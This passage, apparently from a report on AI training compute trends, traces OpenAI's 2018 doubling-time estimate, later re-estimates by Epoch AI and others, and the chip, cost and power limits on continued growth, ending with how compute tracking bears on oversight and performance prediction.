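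OpenAI was already pressing Congress to take an interest in measurement before the study came out. In April 2018, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, made AI measurement and forecasting one of three main topics in his testimony to a House subcommittee (*Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2018). In June, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, compared the increase in training compute to a smartphone battery going from lasting one day to lasting 800 years, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman on the transformative potential of artificial general intelligence* (2018).

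The next day, Brockman took the comparison further before two House subcommittees. According to the transcript, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he predicted that the trend would continue for another five years with proven hardware, after which the battery would last 100 million years. That figure is consistent with a 3.5-month doubling time, which would multiply compute by about 145,000 over five more years, but the study had made no such forecast. In his written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, he said that OpenAI expected the trend to continue, but for the next five years he predicted only "substantial increases in compute each year". Neither version mentioned the 15 systems or the margin of error.

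Brockman used the figure to argue that nobody could rule out near-term artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. When Representative Daniel Lipinski asked why OpenAI expected it sooner than the Government Accountability Office did, Brockman pointed to the growth in compute. Tim Persons, the office's chief scientist, replied that human intelligence was much harder to imitate than this growth suggested, especially since nobody had properly defined it. The figure alone could not settle the disagreement, because nobody could infer from it how much compute general intelligence would require.

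Brockman's main recommendation was that governments should start measuring AI progress. A year later, in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2019) compared the service he wanted the government to fund to weather forecasting. Clark was more careful than Brockman about the trend, noting that it implied heavy spending and that economic forces could change it. Both, however, described the 300,000-fold rise as taking six years instead of a little over five, which, taken literally, gives a doubling time of four months.

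Outside OpenAI, many readers took the study as a sign that powerful AI was closer than they had thought. The forum post *On AI and Compute* describes this as its writer's first reaction. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that the same data could support the opposite conclusion. People already knew how much AI had improved since 2012, so if that improvement had taken far more compute than they realised, each unit of compute had produced less progress than they thought. Faster growth also reaches the limits of money and hardware sooner, and *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) had already examined the limit set by cost. In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Garfinkel considered this pessimistic reading something like the default, since in other sciences people usually treat rapidly rising inputs as a bad sign for future progress. His argument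 is sound unless AI becomes dramatically more useful beyond some amount of compute, which the 2018 data could neither confirm nor rule out.

By late 2019, people were describing the trend as though it were still under way. Hao (2019) wrote of "the doubling time today" in the MIT Technology Review article *The computing power needed to train AI is now rising*, although the newest system in OpenAI's data was almost two years old. A month later, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) repeated that compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It explained the estimation methods in some detail but left out the number of systems and the error range. The report took the figure from OpenAI rather than confirming it independently. OpenAI was helping to develop the index, and Clark sat on the index's steering committee.

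In March 2020, the blogger and former IBM executive Irving Wladawsky-Berger summarised the Stanford report for a general audience and wrote that "AI performance" had doubled every 3.4 months (Wladawsky-Berger, 2020). OpenAI had measured only the amount of computation, so the 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero did not mean that performance had improved by the same factor.

Growth had already slowed by then. At the 2018 pace, the largest training run would have reached well over 100 million times AlexNet's compute by mid-2020. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser (2022), in a policy report also called *AI and Compute*, put one of the largest models released in 2020 at 600,000 times AlexNet's compute, only about double the figure for AlphaGo Zero.

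## How larger datasets revised the growth rate

By 2021, the growth that OpenAI had measured appeared to have almost stopped. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added newer systems to OpenAI's chart and found that the compute of the largest runs had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling around ten times in the previous three years. Staying on the old trend line would have required training a model with roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion, compared with perhaps $5 million to $12 million for GPT-3.

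Two unusually large models, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, partly explain both the fast growth before 2018 and the stall afterwards. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) notes that they used over ten times as much compute as any earlier model, and that language models took more than two years to reach the same scale. Growth therefore looks extremely fast when the measurement ends at AlphaGo Zero and nearly disappears when it starts there. The table uses OpenAI's figures for AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero and Epoch AI's for GPT-3.

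| From | To | Increase | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, September 2012 | AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 300,000x | 3.4 months |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 2.2x | 27 months |
| AlexNet, September 2012 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 660,000x | 4.8 months |

With so few systems at the top, one unusual project can determine the answer. Researchers needed a larger sample.

### 123 systems and three eras

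In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues published an analysis of 123 "milestone" systems from 1952 to 2022, about eight times as many as OpenAI had used in 2018. A system qualified if it learned from data, came with experimental results and advanced the state of the art. It also had to be notable, for example by having more than 1,000 citations or an important deployment. These criteria were harder to apply to systems from 2020 onwards, so the researchers used their own judgement for those.

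They fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute and used the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in the slopes. They drew 1,000 new samples from their data, with some systems appearing several times in a sample and others not at all, and fitted the line again to each one. In every sample they also multiplied each compute estimate by a random factor between ½ and 2 to allow for measurement error. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting slopes.

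| Period | Systems in the fit | Growth per year | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19, all sizes | 1.5x | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022 | 72, regular-scale | 4.3x | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| September 2015 to 2022 | 16, large-scale | 2.3x | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

Sevilla and colleagues called these periods the Pre Deep Learning Era, the Deep Learning Era and the Large-Scale Era. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers. The early growth rate is close to Moore's law and to the rate OpenAI found in its 2019 addendum, but it is based on only 19 systems over almost six decades.

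The acceleration around 2010 is the most solid of these results. When the fit includes all systems, the doubling time is 5.6 months if the second era starts in 2010 and 5.7 months if it starts in 2012, the year of AlexNet. The researchers preferred 2010 because by then others were training large models on graphics chips and getting very good results with deep networks.

They also fitted separate lines for different fields from 2009 on. Compute doubled every 6.0 months in computer vision and every 4.8 months in language. For games the central estimate was 4.5 months, but the interval was so wide that it included no growth. This uncertainty matters for the 2018 result because the three newest systems on OpenAI's trend line all played games.

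### Doubts about the large-scale trend

The case for a separate large-scale trend is much weaker. Sevilla and colleagues picked out the large-scale systems by eye, then looked for a numerical rule that would select them. They chose systems whose log compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average of others published within about two years. They listed 13 systems that could reasonably go on either side of the line, which is a lot for a group of only 16 to 20, depending on the fit.

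Lowering the cut-off for the largest systems from 0.76 to 0.54 expanded the group from 20 systems to 32, but lengthened its doubling time only from 10.3 months to 11.6. Even so, the researchers wrote that they were "not confident in the distinction" and that the slower growth among the largest systems might be noise.

They also checked whether their data contradicted OpenAI's. For the period from AlexNet to AlphaZero, their 31 systems gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, with an interval of 2.8 to 6.2. So the larger sample supports the 2018 finding for the years it covered. (It is not a fully separate check, because they used OpenAI's estimation techniques.) The disagreement is about how to describe what came next, and here the numbers look odd:

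| Period | Systems | Doubling time | Fitted line, start to end (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 months | 10^16 to 10^21 |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 months | 5 × 10^19 to 10^23 |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 93 | 5.7 months | 8 × 10^16 to 7 × 10^22 |

Growth over the whole period is slower than in either half. The trend line for the earlier half ends at 10^21 FLOP and the later one starts 20 times lower, so a single line through both has to be flatter than either. The drop probably comes from which systems happen to fall on each side of the December 2017 split, with the AlphaGo systems pulling up the end of the earlier line. The training compute of typical AI systems surely did not fall by a factor of 20 that month.

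Sevilla and colleagues offered two readings. Either a single trend slowed somewhat after 2017, or a few companies began to spend far more than everyone else in late 2015, creating a second trend above the main one. They preferred the second reading, partly because OpenAI's single trend had failed to predict the years after 2017, though a slowdown would also explain that failure.

Among only the systems that set a new record for compute, training compute doubled every 8.5 months from 2016 to 2022, but the interval of 2.3 to 19.3 months is too wide to be of much use. Without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the doubling time was 7.5 months and the points lay much closer to the trend line. Removing those two systems raised the number of record-setters from seven to nine, because several later systems had used less compute than AlphaGo Zero but more than any of the remaining earlier systems.

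### The 2024 update

By May 2024, Epoch AI had 333 compute estimates for notable models released since 2010, compared with 98 in the 2022 paper. The estimated growth rate fell only slightly, from 4.4x a year to 4.1x, with a 90% interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. At 4.1x a year, training compute doubles every 5.9 months.

From February 2022, when the last analysis ended, to May 2024, estimated growth was 4.4x a year, with an interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. The low end is roughly the growth rate before 2010, and the high end is the 3.4-month doubling time of 2018. Models released in the same month can differ in compute by several orders of magnitude, so a little over two years of data is almost no help in determining whether growth has changed, and it is probably too early to announce a new trend based on a year or two of notable models.

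Most of the notable models are far from the largest of their time. For frontier models, those in the top ten by training compute at release, Epoch AI found growth of 5.3x a year between 2010 and May 2024. It then tested whether one straight line described the trend well by fitting a line with a bend, placed at whatever date fit the data best. It compared the two using a standard score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, and the bent line scored better in every bootstrap sample. The best fit put the bend in January 2018, after which frontier training compute grew at 4.2x a year.

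Frontier growth slowed, as Lyzhov had suspected, but came nowhere near stopping. The date of the slowdown is uncertain, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019. For notable models as a whole, Epoch AI found no convincing evidence of a change in the growth rate and could not rule out that growth had sped up.

All these figures depend on choices about what to count:

| Models in the fit | Growth per year | Interval |
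|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Frontier models (top ten), 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Large-scale models by the 2022 rule, 2010 to May 2024 | 3.7x | 3.4x to 4.0x |
| Frontier models after the bend, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Frontier models after the bend, with both AlphaGo systems | 3.3x | 2.8x to 4.1x |
| Frontier models after a sudden jump, without the AlphaGo systems | 4.8x | 3.8x to 6.0x |
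| Notable language models, June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
| Top ten language models, mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |

Epoch AI labels most of these as 90% intervals, although it labels a few of them 80% elsewhere in the same analysis.

The estimated growth rate depends on which models count as frontier models. The same database gives 5.3x a year with the top-ten rule and 3.7x with the 0.76 rule from 2022, and the two intervals do not overlap. These intervals account for chance in which models are in the sample, but not for the choice of definition, which matters more here. Part of the difference probably arises because researchers now release many more models than they did in 2010. Ten models used to be a large share of the field and are now a tiny one, so the top-ten rule has become stricter. The exact number of models matters less, because any cut-off from the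 top five to the top 20 gives between 5.1x and 5.5x a year.

Epoch AI excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data, which is unlike most modern machine learning. The exclusion is defensible, but it raises the estimated growth rate after 2018 from 3.3x to 4.2x a year. Over five years, compute would grow about 390-fold at the lower rate and about 1,300-fold at the higher one.

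The bent line allows growth to change speed but not the level of compute to jump. Allowing a jump moves the best-fitting date of the break to August 2018 and raises the growth rate after it from 4.2x to 4.8x a year. The data do not clearly favour either version.

Language models need separate treatment because they started from a low base. Their training compute grew 9.5x a year from 2017 and caught up with that of the largest systems of any kind around the release of GPT-3, after which growth slowed to about 5x a year. Someone who measured only language models in 2020 could easily have mistaken this catch-up for a permanent trend.

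Individual companies show similar rates, though each estimate is based on few models. Training compute grew by 5.3x a year for OpenAI's top models, 4.9x for Google DeepMind's and 7.1x for Meta's. For the five main GPT models alone, the estimate is 10.9x a year, with an interval from 4.0x to 62.6x. Epoch AI recommended summarising the growth rate as 4x to 5x a year, which fairly describes the middle of the table but leaves out much of the spread.

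### Checking the rates against later models

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 65 months after AlphaGo Zero. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest model at that point would have taken

1.4 × 10^23 × 2^(65/3.4) ≈ 8 × 10^28 FLOP

Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the extrapolation is too high by a factor of around 4,000. It is more than 100 times higher than even the top of the estimate's range. A five-month doubling time, the slowest that OpenAI's 2018 data allowed, would still have given about 10^27 FLOP, around 55 times the estimate.

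Measuring from AlphaGo Zero understates the growth rate. From AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4, training compute rose about 150-fold, doubling every nine months. From AlexNet to GPT-4, it rose about 45-million-fold, doubling every 4.9 months, or growing 5.4x a year. That is very close to the 5.3x a year that Epoch AI found for frontier models since 2010. Compute did grow exponentially, but more slowly than the 2018 trend line would have predicted if extended.

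Epoch AI ran a similar check on its own growth rates. Starting from GPT-3 at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, it calculated how much training compute the largest models should have used by the time GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model of 2023, came out.

| Model | Released | At 4x a year | At 5x a year | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
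| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |

The match is good, but both models were in the data that produced the growth rates, so this is a test of consistency and not a forecast. Epoch AI therefore also calculated what it would have predicted from data up to June 2020. Until then, training compute had grown by 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x a year for frontier models. Starting from GPT-3, these rates give between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. The estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP is inside that range, but a ninefold range is not very precise for a prediction less than three years ahead.

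In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues forecast that the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP that year if compute kept growing at 4x. The forecast was slightly early. According to Epoch AI, the first model known to pass that threshold was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, which well exceeded it with an estimated 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

### The current estimate

Epoch AI's current estimate, on its November 2026 dashboard, is that training compute has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. This estimate is based on the top five language models, whereas the 2024 figures used the top ten models of any kind, and it starts at about the time language models reached the frontier.

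Other recent fits are a little lower. Epoch AI found a rate of 4.2x a year for frontier models since 2018, and the result changed little when it used the top five, ten or 15 models or starting years from 2017 to 2019. For 428 notable models since 2010, Epoch AI reports a fitted rate of 4.7x a year, with an interval of 4.3x to 5.2x, though the headline still gives 4.4x. The differences between these three rates are not necessarily errors, but anyone quoting one should state which models and years it covers.

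The dashboard gives the 5x rate without a sample size. The models that Epoch AI lists up to September 2025 suggest that the recent end of the fit rests on very few. Only four releases of 2025 were among the five largest language models when they came out:

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10^26 |
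| Llama 4 Behemoth (preview) | Meta | April 2025 | 5.2 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 |

The two largest of the four come from xAI. The figure for GPT-4.5 is more than three times the benchmark-based estimate in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list. Because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish so little, the measured frontier now depends heavily on what people know about xAI.

A rough estimate from the record holders alone is near the bottom of the interval. Record training compute grew 4.2x a year from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra and 4.3x a year from Gemini Ultra to Grok 4. GPT-3 was unusually large for 2020, so a line through the top five models starts lower and rises faster than a line from record to record. For a law focused on the single largest model, 4.2x a year may be the better guide.

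As of September 2026, Grok 4 was still the largest known training run, 14 months after its release. Growth of 5x a year from Grok 4 would bring the largest run to about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. So either growth has slowed, or developers have trained larger models without disclosing enough for outsiders to estimate their compute. Epoch AI describes the rise since 2020 as roughly 10,000-fold, which takes 5.7 years at 5x a year, so the fitted trend probably includes little data from 2026 and can't show which explanation is right.

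Two forum posts have tried to fill the gap with guesses. *My picture of the present in AI* bases its estimate on the computing power a leading company had in late 2025. It assumes that a cluster equivalent to 200,000 H100 chips runs for three months at 40% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, which gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The post offers this as a plausible size for Anthropic's Mythos, among others. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* uses the same number for a 2026 model, which it says is probably Mythos 5. A run of that size would be 2.6 times as large as Grok 4's, and a 5x trend would have reached it around February 2026. The estimate fits the trend quite well, but it is a calculation of what a company could have done with its chips and not evidence of what any company did.

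### One dataset behind many charts

OpenAI, in its 2018 study, and Lyzhov, in a follow-up, used estimates they had collected themselves. Since 2022, almost everyone has used the database that grew out of the paper by Sevilla and colleagues. With permission, the researchers added data from three separate projects, Akronomicon, Computer Progress and AI Tracker.

Our World in Data republishes Epoch AI's estimates, so it is not an independent check on the growth rate. Several other sources are not independent checks either. Stanford's AI Index cites Epoch AI's research, and Rahman and colleagues point to a study of training costs that Epoch AI prepared for the index's 2024 edition. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* uses Epoch AI's database to plot the largest estimate to date for each month up to August 2026.

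Reanalysis by outsiders is more useful, though it checks only part of the work. In 2023, Lohn studied Epoch AI's data with a different definition of the frontier and also found a slowdown after about 2017. The slowdown is therefore less likely to result from Epoch AI's choice of method. Lohn's analysis cannot reveal errors in the compute estimates, because it used Epoch AI's estimates.

Revisions to the shared data can be large, as the AlphaGo systems show. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues listed AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as the first two models above 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's later table gives 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP for AlphaGo Master and 6.5 × 10^20 for AlphaGo Zero, lower by factors of at least 290 and 150. Epoch AI's *Changelog*, which covers its documentation up to July 2025, does not mention the revision. The new figures may leave out the simulated games, which had accounted for most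 of the compute.

With the new figure, the doubling time from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero would be 5.8 months instead of 3.4. OpenAI's conclusion would still have support, since Google's 2016 translation system still gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. But a researcher who downloaded the later table would no longer see the two outliers Epoch AI removed in 2024, or why growth seemed to stall after 2017.

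## What drives the growth and how long it can last

A developer can increase the compute used in a training run by using more chips, using faster ones or running them for longer. Developers have done all three since 2018. Each has a limit, and several researchers have tried to estimate when the growth will have to slow.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

The yearly growth factors of chips, run time, chip speed and utilisation multiply to give the growth factor of compute. Epoch AI fitted separate trend lines to the first three, for frontier models since 2018:

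| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | 40% |
| Length of run | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | 27% |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17x | 3.74x to 4.62x | |

The shares come from logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum. For the number of chips, the share is ln 1.69 / (ln 1.69 + ln 1.53 + ln 1.41) ≈ 0.52 / 1.29, or about 40%.

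The growth rates of the three factors multiply to 3.65x a year, below the direct estimate of 4.17x. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data. Developers disclose different details about different models, so each trend is fitted to a different set of models. For models with all three quantities known, the product grew 4.27x a year, which was not statistically significantly different from the direct estimate. Utilisation may also have improved by about 1.1x a year, but Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models and left it out.

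Only about a quarter of the growth comes from faster chips. Most of it comes from developers buying or renting more chips and running them for longer. Among the top five models, rather than the top ten, the increase in the number of chips accounts for an even larger share of the growth, at 48%.

### What a training run costs

Chips do more computing per dollar every year, so the cost of a run grows more slowly than its compute. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the cost of frontier runs had grown 2.4x a year since 2016 (90% interval 2.0x to 2.9x). Because a developer can reuse its chips, they counted only electricity and the value that the hardware lost during training for each of the 41 runs they studied. They assumed that hardware loses about 28% of its value a year as better chips appear. By this method, GPT-4 cost $40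 million to train, whereas buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million.

Pricing the runs at cloud rental rates instead made the costs about twice as high on average, but the growth rate was nearly the same, at 2.5x a year. The growth rate is therefore more reliable than the cost estimate for any particular model.

Epoch AI's dashboard now gives a growth rate of 3.5x a year for training cost, without showing the calculation. Epoch's other figures give a similar rate. If compute grows 5x a year and a dollar buys 1.49x as much computing each year, cost grows 5 / 1.49 ≈ 3.4x. The older estimate of cost growth covers models of every kind from late 2015 to 2023, including AlphaZero, while the 5x is for language models since 2020. The two cost growth rates probably differ because they describe different runs, not because chips became worse value. Starting from GPT-4, the most expensive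 run at the beginning of 2027 would cost about $1 billion at the older rate and nearly $5 billion at the newer one.

### Forecasts that the trend had to end

In July 2018, two months after OpenAI published its study, Carey calculated when the largest run would become unaffordable. Compute was growing tenfold about once a year, while the price of computing fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest run would grow tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey put AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary experiments, and considered two spending limits:

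- A private company might spend $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. The trend would get there in 3.5 to 4.5 years.
- The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, about what it had spent on the Manhattan Project. That would take 5 to 6 years.

Specialised chips that made computing 1,000 times cheaper would add another three or four years, so the trend could last 3.5 to 10 years at most. Brockman predicted to Congress that the same growth would continue for five more years, which Carey pointed out was already more than private companies could pay for.

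The 3.5-month doubling ended around the time Carey was writing, long before anyone spent $20 billion on a run. Carey had called the dates upper bounds, so the forecast wasn't wrong, but it didn't identify what would stop the trend. Carey's spending limits look low today. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centres, will invest nearly $700 billion this year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all investment in AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year, or 3% of US GDP. That money pays for many systems and uses, but it is three times the share of GDP that Carey thought a government might spend on a single experiment.

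Lohn and Musser made a similar calculation in 2022. They extended the old trend line and priced the compute at Google's cloud rates, about $450 per petaflop/s-day. The largest run would cost over $450 million by the end of 2021, as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion) by May 2023, and more than the entire US GDP by June 2026. Even if computing prices halved every two years, the cost would still exceed GDP by May 2027. They also expected a shortage of chips and growing difficulty in coordinating large numbers of processors, and concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest.

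The 3.4-month doubling had already broken down by GPT-3, which took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days when the trend line called for 20,000. Those figures come from the report by Georgetown's CSET, although it also stated that the doubling had continued more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3. The report's view of what would come next has held up less well. It predicted that progress would depend more on better algorithms than on more compute, and suggested that policy might do better to develop researchers than to outspend rivals on computing power. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the compute used in the largest known training run grew more than 1,600-fold, although CSET's later *Summary of Scaling AI* had suggested that demand for the largest models was slowing.

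Both forecasts showed that compute could not keep doubling every three and a half months. They provide much less evidence about whether it could keep doubling every five or six months. If Carey's calculation is repeated starting from GPT-4's $40 million, with costs growing 3.5x a year, a single run reaches $20 billion in early 2028 and $200 billion around the start of 2030. At 2.4x a year, it reaches those amounts in 2030 and late 2032.

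### Counting hardware instead of models

A second kind of trend data covers hardware, so it doesn't require knowing how a model was made. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected public information on 500 computer systems that could train large models. Among systems that ranked in the top ten when they started operating, performance grew 2.5x a year from 2019 to early 2025, doubling every nine months. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6x a year.

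That slower rate is consistent with training compute growing at over 4x a year. Companies do nearly all the large training runs, and the speed of their systems grew 2.7x a year. The rate is 3.0x if each system is measured by its highest speed in any common number format, because chip speeds have risen most in the shorter formats. Training runs also got 1.4x longer each year. Together, these give compute growth of 3.0 × 1.4 = 4.2x a year, the same as Epoch AI's growth rate for frontier models since 2018. Throughout the period, the largest company systems were about ten times as fast as the largest known training runs required.

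The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so a few missing systems could change the details. It also comes largely from Epoch AI, where three of the four authors worked. But the hardware figures are based on evidence such as company announcements and chip counts, which differs from the evidence behind the model estimates, so the agreement between the two gives some support to both.

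Epoch AI has since begun to track chip sales, who owns and uses the chips, and the data centres that house them. It counts the chips in H100-equivalents, which weight each chip by its computing power relative to one Nvidia H100.

| What is growing | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chip capacity sold per quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5x | 9 months |
| Total chip capacity | Since 2022 | 3.3x | 7 months |
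| Largest single data centre | Since August 2024 | 3.3x | 7 months |
| OpenAI's computing power | 2023 to 2025 | 4x | 6 months |
| Training compute of top language models | Since 2020 | 5x | 5.2 months |

Epoch AI's measure of total capacity has grown faster than the new capacity the industry adds each year. This is because additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when the H100 came out, according to Epoch AI. If additions keep growing 2.5x a year, the total will eventually grow at that rate too.

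These counts also help with the question of whether anyone has trained a larger model than Grok 4. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. (SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX.) Using all of it for 90 days at 40% utilisation, with 16-bit numbers, would give

1.5 × 10^6 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP

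This almost exactly matches the training compute projected for the largest run in December 2026, assuming growth of 5x a year from Grok 4. So a lack of hardware is unlikely to explain why no larger run is publicly known. But Epoch AI lists Anthropic and the software company Cursor as users of the same site, and many of its chips may be used to respond to customers' requests instead of to train models.

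### The limits ahead

**Run length** will probably be the first factor to stop adding to growth. A developer that settles on its methods and chips at the start of a run misses the improvements that arrive before the end. Suppose better algorithms and chips make a month of training e^g times as productive each year. A run of L years that has to finish by a given date then achieves an amount proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that each year algorithms improve 3x and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35x. That makes g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4, so the best length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

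Epoch AI's 90% interval for the limit on training run length is 6.1 to 14.2 months, and it expects the longest runs to reach that limit around May 2027, give or take about two years. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x unless developers added chips faster. Faster progress in algorithms would make runs reach the limit sooner, because developers would gain more by waiting to start a run.

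New chip capacity grows 2.5x a year and training runs get 1.4x longer, which together explain 3.5x annual growth in training compute. To reach 5x a year, leading developers need another factor of about 1.4. They can get it by taking a larger share of the world's chips or by putting more of their own chips into one run.

The leading AI developers have been taking a larger share of the world's computing power. OpenAI's grew about 4x in 2025, while the world's total tripled. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s (90% interval: 1.3 to 2.2 million) and Anthropic had 1.2 million. Together they had perhaps 15% to 20% of the chips in operation. The five leading developers, which are these two, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, probably had less than half. The shift seems to be continuing. Epoch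 AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

A share can't exceed 100%, however. Suppose two companies together have 20% of all AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. After t years their share is 20% × (4/3)^t, which passes 80% within five years. If the total grows only 2.5x a year, their share reaches 100% in less than three and a half years.

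From then on, leading developers can grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining 4x growth would require investment to more than double every year, even with chips getting cheaper. If investment only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of the world economy's current annual output. That seems possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

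Growth is more likely to slow than to stop. If training runs could no longer get longer or use a larger share of the available chips, training compute would grow about as fast as the chip supply. At the supply's current growth rate of 2.5x a year, training compute would increase about 100-fold over five years, compared with 3,100-fold at 5x a year.

**Power.** Pilz and colleagues expected electricity to be the main constraint. The power needs of leading supercomputers had doubled every year, and if that continued, the largest would need 9 gigawatts by 2030, the output of nine nuclear reactors. Developers can afford the electricity, since Cottier and colleagues put energy at only 2% to 6% of the cost of developing a model, but permits, equipment and grid connections are harder to get. By the same extrapolation, the largest system would have two million chips by 2030, between 1% and 27% of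 that year's production, which Pilz and colleagues considered feasible.

So far, construction has been faster than projected. The extrapolated trend put the largest system at the equivalent of one million H100s in June 2027, and Colossus 2 had passed that by November 2026. Developers can also split a training run across several sites, as Google and OpenAI reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5.

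**Money** doesn't seem to be the immediate limit. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how investors lent nearly $50 billion for data centres and chips that Anthropic will use. Anthropic announced the plan when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Most of the lending depended on Google and the chip company Broadcom, which promised to cover part of the losses if the payments stopped. Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest Broadcom-backed part of the chip loan and 8.5% on the unbacked part, although the unbacked part also ranked behind the rest for repayment. This is a single case from a time when revenue was rising very fast. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that investment by five hyperscalers was on course to exceed the cash from their operations, so further growth will depend more on outside lenders staying confident.

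### What this means for oversight

Because spending drives most of the growth, only a few organisations can afford the largest runs. Epoch AI found that five hyperscalers held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. CNAS (2024) expected rising costs to lead to an oligopoly at the frontier. That would leave regulators with fewer companies to oversee, though Lohn and Musser saw such concentration as a threat to competition and to the supply of researchers. The hardware is also concentrated geographically. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

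Hardware on this scale is hard to hide. Anthropic and Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion and draws about 1.1 gigawatts. Epoch AI tracks such sites through satellite images and building permits. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so outsiders can often use these sources to spot new capacity well before anyone trains a model on it. Epoch AI lists a Meta site that should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

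A satellite image doesn't show what the chips are doing, though. OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about equally between serving users and research and development, which includes training, and both can take place in the same buildings. Governments have also lost some direct knowledge, because companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Pilz and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report the performance of their largest systems and the total extent of their infrastructure. The total will matter more if power shortages lead developers to train across several sites, since the size of any one data centre would then be a poor guide to the size of a run.

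## How well training compute predicts performance

The size of a training run matters to a regulator only if it helps predict what the finished model can do. That prediction relies on three assumptions, and the evidence for each is weaker than for the one before. The first is that more compute reduces the model's prediction error, the second is that a smaller error leads to higher benchmark scores, and the third is that higher scores mean more skill at tasks that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computers or making pathogens.

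### From compute to loss

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. If p were always 13.5%, the loss would be 2. A loss of zero would require predicting every token with certainty, which no model can do because most sentences could continue in many ways.

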